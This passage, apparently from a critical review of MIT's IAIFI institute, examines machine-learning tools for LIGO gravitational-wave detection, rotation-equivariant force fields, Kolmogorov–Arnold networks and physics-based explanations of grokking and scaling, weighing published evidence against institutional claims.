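Aframe went live in the second half of the fourth run. According to Gupta and colleagues, it was the first AI search to detect multiple black-hole mergers in real time. All 23 mergers it detected appeared in public alerts, and template searches also found them. This confirms that Aframe works, but it hasn't yet found a merger that the other searches missed. Its speed is also of limited use for black-hole mergers, which usually give off no light for telescopes to detect.

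Speed matters much more for neutron stars, whose collisions can produce light that fades quickly. Their signals can last a minute or so in LIGO's range, far longer than Aframe's 1.5-second window. In their 2026 paper, Gupta and colleagues solve this by compressing the signal. The way its frequency rises depends mainly on one combination of the two masses, the chirp mass:

ℳ = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

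A pair of 1.4-solar-mass neutron stars has a chirp mass of about 1.2 solar masses. The software tries 100 possible chirp masses and, for each one, removes the expected rise in frequency from the data. If a value is close to correct, much of the signal's power ends up in a short stretch near the merger. The network then examines the ten most promising versions. The group is in effect using templates again, but it needs only 100 rough ones.

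They tested this version on a rehearsal dataset that LIGO and its partners had used to prepare for the fourth run. The dataset contained 1,790 sufficiently loud simulated neutron-star mergers.

| Search | Found at under one false alarm a month | Found at under one a year |
|---|---|---|
| Aframe | 671 | 572 |
| MBTA | 648 | 619 |
| GstLAL | 528 | 497 |
| SPIIR | 462 | 414 |
| PyCBC | 286 | 187 |

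Aframe found the most signals at the looser threshold, and MBTA, a template search, found the most at the stricter one. Aframe needed one mid-range GPU and took about 4.7 seconds to report an event, roughly half as long as the template searches. This version has not yet run live. If it performs as well in the next observing run, it will produce alerts faster and with less computing power, but probably won't add many detections.

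### GWAK

Some violent events, such as exploding stars, produce waves too irregular or too hard to calculate for a useful template. GWAK (Gravitational Wave Anomalous Knowledge) searches for these waves with five autoencoders, the kind of network used in the CMS anomaly triggers. In *GWAK*, Raikman, Moreno and colleagues (2023) trained one on black-hole mergers, two on simple wave pulses at low and high frequencies, one on glitches and one on ordinary background. They hoped that an unknown signal would at least look more like a merger or a pulse than like noise.

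GWAK takes 50 milliseconds of data from both detectors. It measures how well each autoencoder reproduces the data from each detector, which gives ten numbers, and adds two measures of how closely the detectors' data agree. The final score is a weighted sum of these 12 numbers. The researchers did not train the autoencoders on supernovae, but they chose the weights using examples that included simulated supernovae, so the supernova test was not completely blind.

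At one false alarm a year, GWAK did about as well as MLy, another machine-learning search, on mergers and simple pulses, but worse on supernovae and random bursts. GWAK could detect supernovae at a false-alarm rate of one or two a month only if their signal-to-noise ratio was at least about 20 to 25. Aframe's tests included mergers with a ratio as low as 8.

*A Neural Network-Based Search for Unmodeled Transients* (Raikman, Moreno and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's next search, which covered 203 days of data from the third run. The researchers compared GWAK's candidates with 10,000 years of time-shifted data, which took 4,500 GPU-hours to analyze. GWAK found three known mergers and nothing new. The researchers concluded that the strongest remaining candidate was a glitch, since noise would produce one as strong about once a month.

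The researchers also searched periods that most searches leave out because of known disturbances. Some events from these periods looked very significant when compared with background from quieter periods. When the researchers included the disturbed periods in the background, they found that noise produces similar events every few weeks. Time shifts give a reliable estimate of the background only if the shifted data is as noisy as the data being searched. In 2024 the group named MLy, not GWAK, as a machine-learning search already in use at LIGO and its partner observatories.

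### IAIFI's share

The original DeepClean paper appeared in May 2020, before the NSF announced IAIFI. Phil Harris, an IAIFI member, co-authored the five later papers on the three tools, which links them to the institute, but none of them lists IAIFI as an affiliation or acknowledges its award. All five acknowledge the award that funds A3D3, the other NSF institute where Harris has a leading role, so A3D3 has a better claim to the credit.

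GWAK is a good example of a method moving between branches of physics, which was a main reason for creating IAIFI. Harris and four colleagues published the underlying idea in 2021 as a way to look for new particles in collider data. This doesn't show that IAIFI made the transfer to gravitational waves possible, since A3D3 also works across both fields.

MIT News says the institute's astrophysics researchers have used machine learning to "uncover new cosmic phenomena" and improve LIGO's sensitivity, but it doesn't name the projects. These three tools have not uncovered a new phenomenon, and the evidence that DeepClean improves sensitivity comes from recorded data.

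### Deep Loop Shaping

Deep Loop Shaping, the most striking recent use of AI at LIGO, was developed mainly outside IAIFI. DeepClean removes noise from recorded data, while Deep Loop Shaping prevents some of the noise by controlling the angle of the mirrors, which the laser tends to push out of alignment. The angle sensors work well for slow movements, but between 10 and 30 Hz they record mostly their own noise. A controller that reacts strongly to the sensors passes this noise on to the mirrors, but it may lose control of them if it reacts weakly.

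Buchli and colleagues trained a small network in simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Three filters separate different frequencies. One is used to check that the mirrors stay aligned, and the other two are used to check that the controller adds little noise at higher frequencies. Each check gives a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the three scores, so the network can't make up for failing one check by doing well on the others. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of about 0.08.

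In tests at Livingston in 2024, the network ran the most difficult angle control for well over an hour in total. It cut the noise from that control more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 Hz, and up to 100-fold at some frequencies. LIGO's total noise fell by much less because the detector has many other sources of noise. Less noise in this frequency range would help LIGO detect heavier black holes and give earlier warning of neutron-star collisions.

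Researchers at Google DeepMind, Caltech and Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute conceived the project together. DeepMind's researchers developed the learning system, all three groups worked on the simulations, and people from DeepMind and Caltech's LIGO Laboratory ran the network on the detector. IAIFI has only a slight connection to the project, through Lisa Barsotti, an MIT physicist on its steering committee. She is one of well over 100 people in the LIGO Instrument Team, which runs the observatory and shares authorship of the paper.

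LIGO calls the method "still a proof-of-concept", and GeekWire reported that the team hopes to use it routinely at both sites. Using it for all the mirror controls could add hundreds of detections a year, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), but the published tests at LIGO so far cover only one of these controls.

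## Neural network designs taken from physics and mathematics

According to MIT News, IAIFI researchers build knowledge from physics into neural networks, which makes them "more reliable, interpretable, and data-efficient". Institute members helped develop two well-known designs that can be used to test this claim. Rotation-equivariant networks need much less training data than ordinary networks, although very large ordinary networks can now match their accuracy. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) can produce readable formulas for small problems, but they have shown no general advantage over ordinary networks.

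### Forces that turn with the molecule

Chemists simulate a molecule by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny distance and repeating this many times. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces, but the calculation is too slow for long simulations. Many researchers therefore train a neural network on a limited number of quantum calculations and use its faster predictions instead. Each training example takes computing time to produce, so a network that needs fewer examples saves time.

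Suppose a water molecule lies flat on a page, with one hydrogen atom too far to the right of the oxygen. The force on that hydrogen points left, or (−1, 0) in some unit. If the molecule rotates 90 degrees counterclockwise, the hydrogen is above the oxygen and the force must point down, (0, −1). A network that still predicted (−1, 0) would push the hydrogen sideways instead of back toward the oxygen.

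Geiger and Smidt (2022), in *e3nn*, describe free software for building networks that can't make this mistake. Tess Smidt is an MIT computer scientist on IAIFI's steering committee. The software labels every quantity inside the network by how it behaves under rotation. Scalars, such as energies, stay the same, and vectors, such as forces, turn with the molecule. Quantities with five or more components follow more complicated rules. The network can combine quantities only in ways that respect their labels. For example, from vectors x₁, x₂ and y and a scalar s, it can make

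new scalar = w₁(x₁·y) + w₂(x₂·y)

new vector = w₃ s x₁ + w₄ s x₂

Training adjusts the weights w. The products x₁·y and x₂·y depend only on lengths and angles, so rotating all the vectors doesn't change the new scalar. The new vector rotates with the others, whatever the weights are. The usual step of replacing negative numbers with zero would break this rule, because it would erase the left-pointing vector (−1, 0) but keep the same vector when it is rotated to point right. Equivariant networks instead scale the whole vector by a factor computed from scalars.

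If every layer is equivariant, so is the whole network. For two layers f and h and any rotation g,

h(f(g·x)) = h(g·f(x)) = g·h(f(x))

The guarantee therefore holds even before training starts.

NequIP, a network for predicting forces, uses e3nn's building blocks. Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues described the design in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (2021), published in *Nature Communications* in 2022. NequIP predicts only the energy E and calculates the force on each atom from the energy's slope, F = −∂E/∂r. A network that used only the distances between atoms could also calculate forces this way, and they would rotate correctly with the atoms. NequIP differs from such a network by passing vectors as well as scalars between atoms.

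An atom with two neighbors, each one unit away, shows why this helps. If the neighbors are on opposite sides, the arrows pointing to them cancel, but if they are at right angles, the arrows add up to one of length √2. The distances are the same in both cases, so a layer that uses only those distances can't distinguish a straight molecule from a bent one.

### How much training data the symmetry saves

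One test of NequIP used liquid water and ice under three sets of conditions, for four systems in total. An earlier network, DeepMD, had been trained on 133,500 quantum calculations of these systems, while NequIP was trained on 133. When trained with nearly all the weight on forces, NequIP had force errors less than half the size of DeepMD's on all four systems.

Its energy errors were larger, by a factor of 1.7 for the liquid and up to about 16 for ice. Putting more weight on energies reduced those errors, but the force errors were then larger than DeepMD's in three of the four systems. The thousandfold saving therefore applies to forces but not to everything the network predicts. One reason is that a calculation with N atoms supplies 3N force components but only one energy, so 133 calculations supply many force components but only 133 energies.

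DeepMD differs from NequIP in many ways, so this test can't show how much of the saving comes from the symmetry. Batzner and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison by restricting their own network to scalars. When trained on about 1,000 aspirin structures, the network had an average force error of 41.9 meV/Å with scalars only, 12.9 with vectors added, and 8.5 with two further types of quantity. For liquid water, networks with vectors did better than scalar-only ones at every training set size from 10 to 1,000 structures, and their error fell faster as the data grew. The faster fall surprised the researchers, because a better design usually lowers the error by a constant factor without changing how quickly it falls. The result held when they controlled for the number of parameters.

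The group also tested a physical prediction, because a model with small force errors can still produce a poor simulation. After training on 2,500 structures of a battery material, NequIP predicted how fast lithium moves through the material, and its result was within 9% of that from a full quantum simulation.

IAIFI's claim to this work rests mainly on Smidt's membership. The NequIP paper gives Smidt's affiliations as MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and doesn't list IAIFI. NequIP's layers come from tensor field networks, a design Smidt helped introduce in 2018, two years before IAIFI existed.

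### Learning the symmetry from examples

The alternative, called data augmentation, is to train an ordinary network on rotated copies of each example until it learns the symmetry. Geiger and Smidt wrote that this increases the training needed 500-fold. But many AI researchers expect large general-purpose networks to overtake specialized ones eventually, as they have in language and vision. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) cites AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, as part of a recent trend toward ordinary networks in geometric problems.

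Whether a network can learn a symmetry from data depends on how many transformed copies of the training examples it needs. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate this number for several symmetries. For rotations, they assume that forces can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 Å, and that the atoms that matter lie within about 4 Å. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4π × 4², or about 200 Å². Dividing it into patches of 0.1 × 0.1 Å gives about 20,000 orientations, which is many but feasible for a large dataset.

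Other symmetries are much harder to learn. A network would need a million copies of a structure to learn shifts within a box 10 Å wide, and 30!, or about 3 × 10³², to learn that the labels of 30 identical neighbors can be swapped. Nearly all modern networks in this field therefore build in these two symmetries, and researchers mostly disagree about whether to build in rotation. Similar counting may explain why gauge symmetry was so valuable in lattice QCD, where every grid point has a separate rotation.

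In an early large test, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained an equivariant and a non-equivariant transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict how solid objects move and collide. With limited data the equivariant network did better, but augmentation closed the gap if training went through the examples enough times. With unlimited data, the equivariant network did better at every computing budget over a thousandfold range. However, Brehmer and colleagues measured these budgets in theoretical operations, and their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time.

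In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) make a stronger case for built-in symmetry. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that the error fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. A larger γ means extra computation reduces the error more.

| Network | What it uses to represent geometry | γ | Error left after 10 times more computing |
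|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Raw positions, with no rotation rule | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Scalars and vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | Scalars, vectors and higher types | 0.40 | 40% |

If these trends continued, the advantage of equivariance would keep growing with scale. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of theoretical operations. They also penalized the ordinary network for predictions that didn't rotate properly, but this did not improve its γ.

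The four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC scales better than EGNN although it has no internal vectors, perhaps because it processes atoms four at a time. Better evidence comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's changes to a single network, eSEN, whose γ rose when they allowed higher types of quantity in it.

Bigi and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with PET, a much larger ordinary network with 730 million parameters. On a standard test of identifying stable materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925, where 1 is perfect. On a set of molecular tests, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. The smaller PET made three times as many passes through the training data, but each pass took less computation, and the researchers think the total was about the same.

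The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested a simple ordinary network that had to fit on one GPU, and they left out transformers because training them was unstable, whereas PET has a transformer inside each layer. The γ of 0.14 therefore describes one ordinary network and may not apply to better ones. PET also matched eSEN, the network that scaled best in the 2025 study, which is hard to explain if ordinary networks must fall further behind as they grow.

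A chemist with only a few hundred quantum calculations to train on should still use an equivariant network. For a company with tens of millions of calculations, the choice depends more on speed, which developers of both equivariant and non-equivariant networks are trying to improve. *E3J* (2026), for instance, presents new software that runs e3nn-style operations efficiently on GPUs and Google's chips.

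### Networks made of curves

KANs take their structure from a theorem in pure mathematics. In the 1950s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded region, is a combination of sums and continuous functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

Here p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. For two variables, there are ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. The formula is exact, as *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) emphasizes, while the corresponding theorem for ordinary networks guarantees only a good approximation.

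Multiplication seems to need two variables at once, but

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For x = 3 and y = 5, the formula xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Adding and subtracting are sums, and squaring is a function of one variable.

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a trainable network. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by a number and each node applies the same fixed nonlinear function. In a KAN, each connection applies its own adjustable curve and the nodes only add. A KAN for xy needs two inputs, two middle nodes and one output. The middle nodes compute x + y and x − y, and the outer curves square these and divide by 4, the second with a minus sign. A trained network of this kind used a slightly different solution, 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²).

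Each curve is mainly a spline, a chain of short cubic pieces that join smoothly:

φ(x) = w_b b(x) + w_s Σᵢ cᵢ Bᵢ(x)

The function b is fixed and smooth. Each Bᵢ is a small bump that is zero outside a narrow range, and training adjusts the coefficient cᵢ that sets its height. The researchers can start with three intervals per curve and later divide them more finely without retraining from scratch.

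To get a formula from a KAN, researchers add a penalty that shrinks unnecessary curves, then remove the nodes that hardly matter. In one example, the data came from exp(sin(πx) + y²). Pruning reduced the KAN's middle nodes from five to one, and the three remaining curves looked like a sine, a square and an exponential. The user or the software picks a known function F for each curve and fits its scale and position using cF(ax + b) + d. After a little more training, the program printed the original formula, with π rounded to 3.14.

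Halverson, a co-author, told Northeastern Global News that the theorem backs the design, but its support is limited. The one-variable functions in the theorem can be jagged, even fractal, and smooth splines fit such functions poorly. For this reason, Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio subtitled their 1989 paper on neural networks "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant". Liu and colleagues answer that most functions in science have smooth representations if the network can have more layers than the theorem uses, but they acknowledge that they know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks.

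They prove that if a smooth representation exists, cubic splines with G intervals can reduce the error in proportion to G⁻⁴, so doubling the number of intervals cuts it by a factor of 16. In their example, the error fell more like G⁻³.

### The original tests and the knots

Five of the KAN paper's eight authors listed IAIFI as an affiliation. The paper's tests mostly involved known formulas. The best KAN had a lower error than the best ordinary network on all 15 special functions from mathematics and physics. On 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the two did about equally well.

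Another test used the networks to solve a differential equation. A KAN with about 100 parameters had an error of around 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary network with about 10,000. Liu and colleagues warned that this comparison might be unfair, because the true solution was a simple formula, which suits KANs. They also reported that KANs typically took ten times longer to train.

The best-known test of KANs was in knot theory. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop, and an invariant is a property that stays the same when the loop is bent but not cut. DeepMind researchers had trained a network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. By studying which inputs mattered, mathematicians found and proved a new theorem. DeepMind's network had about 300,000 parameters and was right 78.0% of the time. A KAN with 31 curves and about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time.

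Soon after the paper appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an ordinary network with only 60 parameters could reach 80%, as Liu and colleagues report in a later version. The problem could therefore be solved with far fewer than 300,000 parameters, and most of the apparent saving comes from the size of DeepMind's network.

### Comparisons at equal size and cost

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two designs first with equal numbers of parameters and then with equal amounts of computation. These comparisons differ because splines take so much computation to evaluate. By the paper's formulas, a connection in a small KAN, with three intervals per cubic spline, has 9 parameters and needs about 204 operations, compared with one parameter and two operations for an ordinary connection. With equal parameters, the KAN therefore needs about 11 times as much computation. *PowerMLP*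 (2024) also gives a ratio of more than 10.

| Task | Result in Yu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|
| 8 general datasets | Ordinary networks better on 6, KAN on 1, and 1 about equal |
| 8 image datasets | Ordinary networks better on all 8 |
| 2 audio datasets | Ordinary networks better on both |
| 2 text datasets | Ordinary networks better on 1, mixed on the other |
| 8 formulas, equal parameters | KAN better on 7 |
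| 8 formulas, equal computation | About equal overall |

Yu and colleagues then replaced the fixed functions in an ordinary network with splines, which are adjustable curves. This network matched or beat the KAN on all eight formulas. The KAN's advantage on formulas therefore seems to come from its adjustable curves rather than from the arrangement that the theorem inspired.

In August 2024, Liu and colleagues released KAN 2.0, which adds multiplication nodes so that a network no longer has to build the product xy out of squares. The original paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. *Singularity Formation* (2026), by one of the KAN authors, still describes KANs as more accurate than ordinary networks for fitting functions and solving differential equations.

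Independent results from 2026 are mixed. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports that ordinary networks were slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and faster to train. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), which compares the two on 12 spreadsheet-style datasets, the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. They took more than 30 seconds to train, while ordinary networks usually took under five. Their predictions often took more than 100 milliseconds, compared with three for ordinary networks. Some of this slowness comes from the software, and programmers are still writing faster versions, such as *KANLib* (2026). For now, KANs are mainly useful for small problems whose answer may be a formula.

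### Reliable, interpretable and data-efficient

Equivariance makes a network consistent but not necessarily reliable, because the network can still make the same mistake from every angle. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), networks with built-in rotation symmetry score above 0.98 for equivariance, and mostly 1.000, while PET and two other families of ordinary networks score close to zero. Training the ordinary networks on more rotated copies improves their scores with little extra computation. In a separate test, some large networks had learned mirror symmetry almost perfectly and others hadn't, and the amount of training data alone didn't predict which had.

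Small violations of symmetry usually do little harm, and PET is very accurate despite its score, but they can sometimes change a result completely. Titanium has a highly symmetrical crystal form that is unstable at low temperature. With an equivariant network, this crystal stays unchanged because the forces cancel exactly. When Bigi and colleagues used PET to adjust the crystal without constraints, its tiny errors caused the structure to change into a different form. They could prevent this by removing any force that broke the crystal's symmetry. So ordinary networks can also be safe if the user knows about the problem.

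KANs are a weaker example of a reliable design from IAIFI than the monotonic networks at LHCb, which guarantee a property that physicists specifically needed. Liu and colleagues suggested that KANs would remember old tasks while learning new ones, because each example changes only a small part of a curve. KANs did this when learning a simple curve with five peaks. Yu and colleagues then taught networks to recognize the handwritten digits 0–2, then 3–5, then 6–9. Afterward, the KANs got every digit from the first two groups wrong, while an ordinary network with 400,000 parameters still got 74% of the first group and 65% of the second right.

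Equivariant networks are only slightly easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Their labels show whether an internal quantity is a scalar or a vector, but not what it means. The case for calling KANs interpretable is much stronger, at least when they are small. The researchers expected a KAN to need five layers to compute Einstein's rule for adding velocities, which is (u + v)/(1 + uv) with the speed of light set to 1, but the trained KAN used two. Two layers are enough because physicists can convert each velocity into a quantity called rapidity, add the rapidities and convert back. Someone who had never heard of rapidity might have discovered it from the curves the KAN learned.

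The knots were a harder test. The mathematicians who worked with DeepMind had found a short formula, a ratio involving three invariants, that predicts the signature with 83.1% accuracy. The best formula the KAN found automatically reached 84.0%, but it is a long combination of exponentials, sines and tangents that gives very little insight. Liu and colleagues got a formula close to the mathematicians' (82.8%) only after telling the software to look for a ratio of polynomials. They also searched for relations among all 18 invariants and reported that the three they found were already known.

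Size is the other limit on how much people can learn by looking at a KAN's curves. One KAN in *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) has 784 inputs, 128 middle nodes and 10 outputs. That makes 101,632 curves, too many for anyone to learn much from them.

Data efficiency is the best-supported part of the claim for equivariant networks, since NequIP's advantage shrank when Batzner and colleagues switched the vectors off and changed nothing else. Most of the evidence for KANs doesn't address data efficiency. The original paper emphasizes how few parameters they need, which doesn't show that they need fewer examples. In one of its tests, with 1,000 training examples, a KAN with five middle nodes became less accurate on new data once its curves had more than about 50 intervals, because it fit the training examples too closely. A KAN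 with one middle node, the right number for that formula, did better. A KAN with the right shape can therefore learn a lot from little data, but finding that shape is often part of the problem.

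## Using physics to explain how neural networks learn

In its second phase, IAIFI plans to do more work on the "physics of AI", which includes explaining why neural networks behave as they do. Its members have already published two well-known explanations. One predicts how much data a small network needs before it can do sums that weren't in its training data. The other explains why language models improve steadily as they get larger, by treating what they learn as a long list of separate skills. Both work on simple problems the researchers designed, but the evidence that they describe large language models is much weaker.

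### What the institute has said about its plans

In MIT News' *On the future of AI and the mathematical and physical sciences* (2026), Thaler described three ways science can improve AI. Scientific reasoning can shape the design of AI systems, as it did for rotation-equivariant networks. Scientific problems can push researchers to invent new algorithms, such as those that select particle collisions in real time. Scientific tools can help explain how AI works. Thaler suggested that MIT should fund this "science of AI".

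The institute has published few details of its plans. The NSF's abstract for the renewal mentions representation learning, robust AI and reinforcement learning, and adds that researchers are using physics principles "to better understand AI itself". IAIFI's *Domain Impact* gives nearly the same list. In June 2026 IAIFI said it would soon share "ambitious plans" to expand its reach and impact, but the news on its home page through October doesn't include them. Members' existing work is therefore the best guide to the second phase.

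### Untrained networks as random fields

Much of Halverson's research compares neural networks with the quantum fields that describe particles. The comparison is simplest for a very wide network before any training. Suppose a network has one middle layer of N units:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢx)

Each unit multiplies the input x by a random number wᵢ, applies a nonlinear step σ, and multiplies the result by another random number aᵢ. For any input, the output is a sum of N independent random contributions. By the central limit theorem, such a sum follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, when N is large. The outputs for several inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Plotting f for many of these networks would produce a collection of random curves, which mathematicians call a Gaussian random field. In the 1990s, Radford Neal worked this out for networks with one middle layer, and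 other researchers later extended it to deeper ones.

In physics, a Gaussian field describes particles that pass through each other without interacting. A network of finite width is not exactly Gaussian. Let h be one unit's contribution, with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Then the average fourth power of the output is

⟨f⁴⟩ = 3 + (⟨h⁴⟩ − 3)/N

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If each of N units contributes either +1 or −1, the kurtosis of their sum is 3 − 2/N, which is 2.8 for ten units and 2.998 for a thousand. In physics, the difference from 3 corresponds to an interaction between particles, which gets weaker as the network gets wider.

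Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner set out this correspondence in August 2020, the month the NSF announced IAIFI, so the institute can't have prompted it. In *Building Quantum Field Theories Out of Neurons* (2021), Halverson did the reverse, using random networks to construct field theories. The institute did support some of the later work, since *Universality of Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) acknowledges its first award. Research on the subject continues, with *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width* and *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer* both dating from August 2026.

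So far this research seems to have done more for physics than for AI. The simple calculation above applies to an untrained network. Training adjusts all the parameters together, so they stop being independent. Many of the recent papers use networks to build theories of strings or other physical systems, not to explain how AI learns. Halverson told Northeastern Global News that the comparison has led to direct advances in new AI systems. The article's example is the KAN, but its design comes from a theorem about functions, not from quantum fields.

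### The shape of the loss

Robin Walters tries to explain why the loss landscape has the shape it does, while other researchers draw simplified three-dimensional pictures of it. The field is still fairly informal. "We do a lot of guess and checks and art," Walters told Northeastern Global News.

Symmetry explains part of the landscape's shape. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units has 10! (about 3.6 million) equivalent arrangements, so every low point in the landscape has that many copies.

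Other symmetries turn low points into long valleys. If a single unit computes a·max(0, wx) and the right answer for positive x is 6x, then w = 2 and a = 3 fit perfectly, but so do w = 1 and a = 6, or w = 0.1 and a = 60. The lowest points form a curve, aw = 6. The valley's steepness varies along this curve in proportion to a² + w², which is 13 at the first of these points and about 3,600 at the last. A training step that is safe at the first point could badly overshoot at the last, although both networks compute the same thing. Gauge symmetry creates a similar redundancy in lattice QCD.

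Walters joined the institute recently, so this research is more a sign of what the second phase may include than a product of the first.

### How a network learns to add

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that some networks learning arithmetic first get all their training examples right while still failing on new ones. Training continues with little visible progress until, perhaps thousands of steps later, the networks start getting new examples right too. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement "grokking".

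*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explains grokking with a much simpler network. All six authors gave IAIFI as an affiliation, and three of them had designed the monotonic networks that LHCb uses. The paper's network learns to add whole numbers from 0 to 9, but it receives them only as ten different symbols, with no information about their values. For each symbol i, it learns a vector Eᵢ, called an embedding. To add i and j, it adds their embeddings and passes the result to a second part, the decoder, which has to produce the answer. There are 55 possible pairs, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one. The researchers train the network on some of these pairs and test it on the rest.

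With random embeddings, the decoder can still memorize an answer for each training pair, but it has no basis for answering a new one. Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14 and has never seen 5 + 9. If the embeddings happen to satisfy

E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈

then the decoder receives the same input for both pairs and gives the right answer to both. The four embeddings form a parallelogram. If all ten embeddings lie on a line at equal distances, every equation of this kind holds, and the network can add any new pair whose total appeared in training.

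Physicists often use an "effective theory", which keeps the few quantities that matter most and ignores the rest. Liu and his co-authors ignored the decoder and assumed that training simply pulls together pairs with the same total. Their effective loss is the average of

|Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

over all matching pairs in the training set, divided by the total squared size of the embeddings, so that shrinking them all doesn't count as progress.

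The theory predicts that the network needs about 40% of the pairs to learn addition properly. Putting ten embeddings on an evenly spaced line takes eight independent equations, because only the line's starting point and spacing can remain free. A training set with 40% of the pairs contains 22 of them, which on average cover about 14 different totals. Each pair after the first with a given total adds one equation, so this set gives roughly 22 − 14 = 8 equations, and a smaller set usually gives too few.

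In experiments with real networks, the time needed to form the evenly spaced line changed sharply at about the same 40%. The theory also predicts how long the line takes to form. Deviations from it shrink in proportion to exp(−λt), where λ depends on the training set. After a time of 3/λ, the slowest deviation has shrunk to 5% of its original size. More data usually makes λ larger, so the network should learn faster. The real networks followed this trend, but their times differed from the predicted ones. Liu and colleagues think this may be because the theory leaves out the decoder.

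The decoder matters more for the delay itself, since a network groks when the decoder memorizes the examples before the embeddings line up. The researchers varied how fast each part learned and how strongly training penalized large parameters in the decoder. They counted a network as successful if it passed 90% accuracy within 100,000 steps, and found four kinds of behavior:

| Behavior | Training examples | New examples |
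|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Learned | Learned less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Learned | Learned at least 1,000 steps later |
| Memorization | Learned | Not learned |
| Confusion | Not learned | Not learned |

Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorization. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that badly chosen settings cause it and that better ones can prevent it.

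They also trained a small transformer on clock arithmetic with 53 numbers, where 50 + 5 equals 2. The embeddings had no visible pattern while the network was memorizing, but they formed a circle when it began to answer new questions correctly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the wait to under 1,000 steps and eliminated grokking. With suitable settings, the researchers also made a network grok images of handwritten digits, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

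The paper ends by suggesting that theories like this could make AI more transparent and predictable, which would help keep advanced systems safe. This hope is reasonable, though a network that adds ten symbols is very far from an advanced system.

Later research also suggests that learning a good representation is only part of the explanation. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) extends the study of grokking to other kinds of model, including Gaussian processes, which use the same mathematics as the random fields above. These models have no embeddings or internal circuits to organize, so theories based on those structures can't explain grokking in them. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Even when this model has almost the right weight on the one useful feature, leftover effects of irrelevant features can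 delay or prevent good performance on new examples. Researchers still don't agree on what determines the length of the delay, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes another answer.

### Looking for grokking in language models

Language models learn under very different conditions. Developers usually train them on each piece of text about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out, so there is no long period in which a model keeps training on examples it has already memorized. The text also comes from many sources and doesn't follow a single rule the way addition does. A model may improve on one kind of task long before another. Researchers therefore have to redefine grokking before they can look for it in a language model.

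*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) applies one such definition to models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters. It tests them on five points of English grammar from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs with only one grammatical sentence in each. The researchers divided the test examples according to the models' exposure to related material in their training text, then treated one group as training examples and the other as new ones. The models consistently reached high accuracy on the first group before the second.

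This is some evidence that delayed generalization occurs outside toy problems. But the models may have trained on other sentences that follow the same grammatical rule, so the "new" examples may not be new in the way an unseen sum is. The largest model is also tiny by current standards. The result doesn't show that the parallelogram theory, or anything like it, explains the delay.

### Scaling laws from a list of skills

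A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss falls by roughly the same percentage for each tenfold increase in parameters, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. But particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. IAIFI's example is that GPT-4 could write working code and earlier models couldn't.

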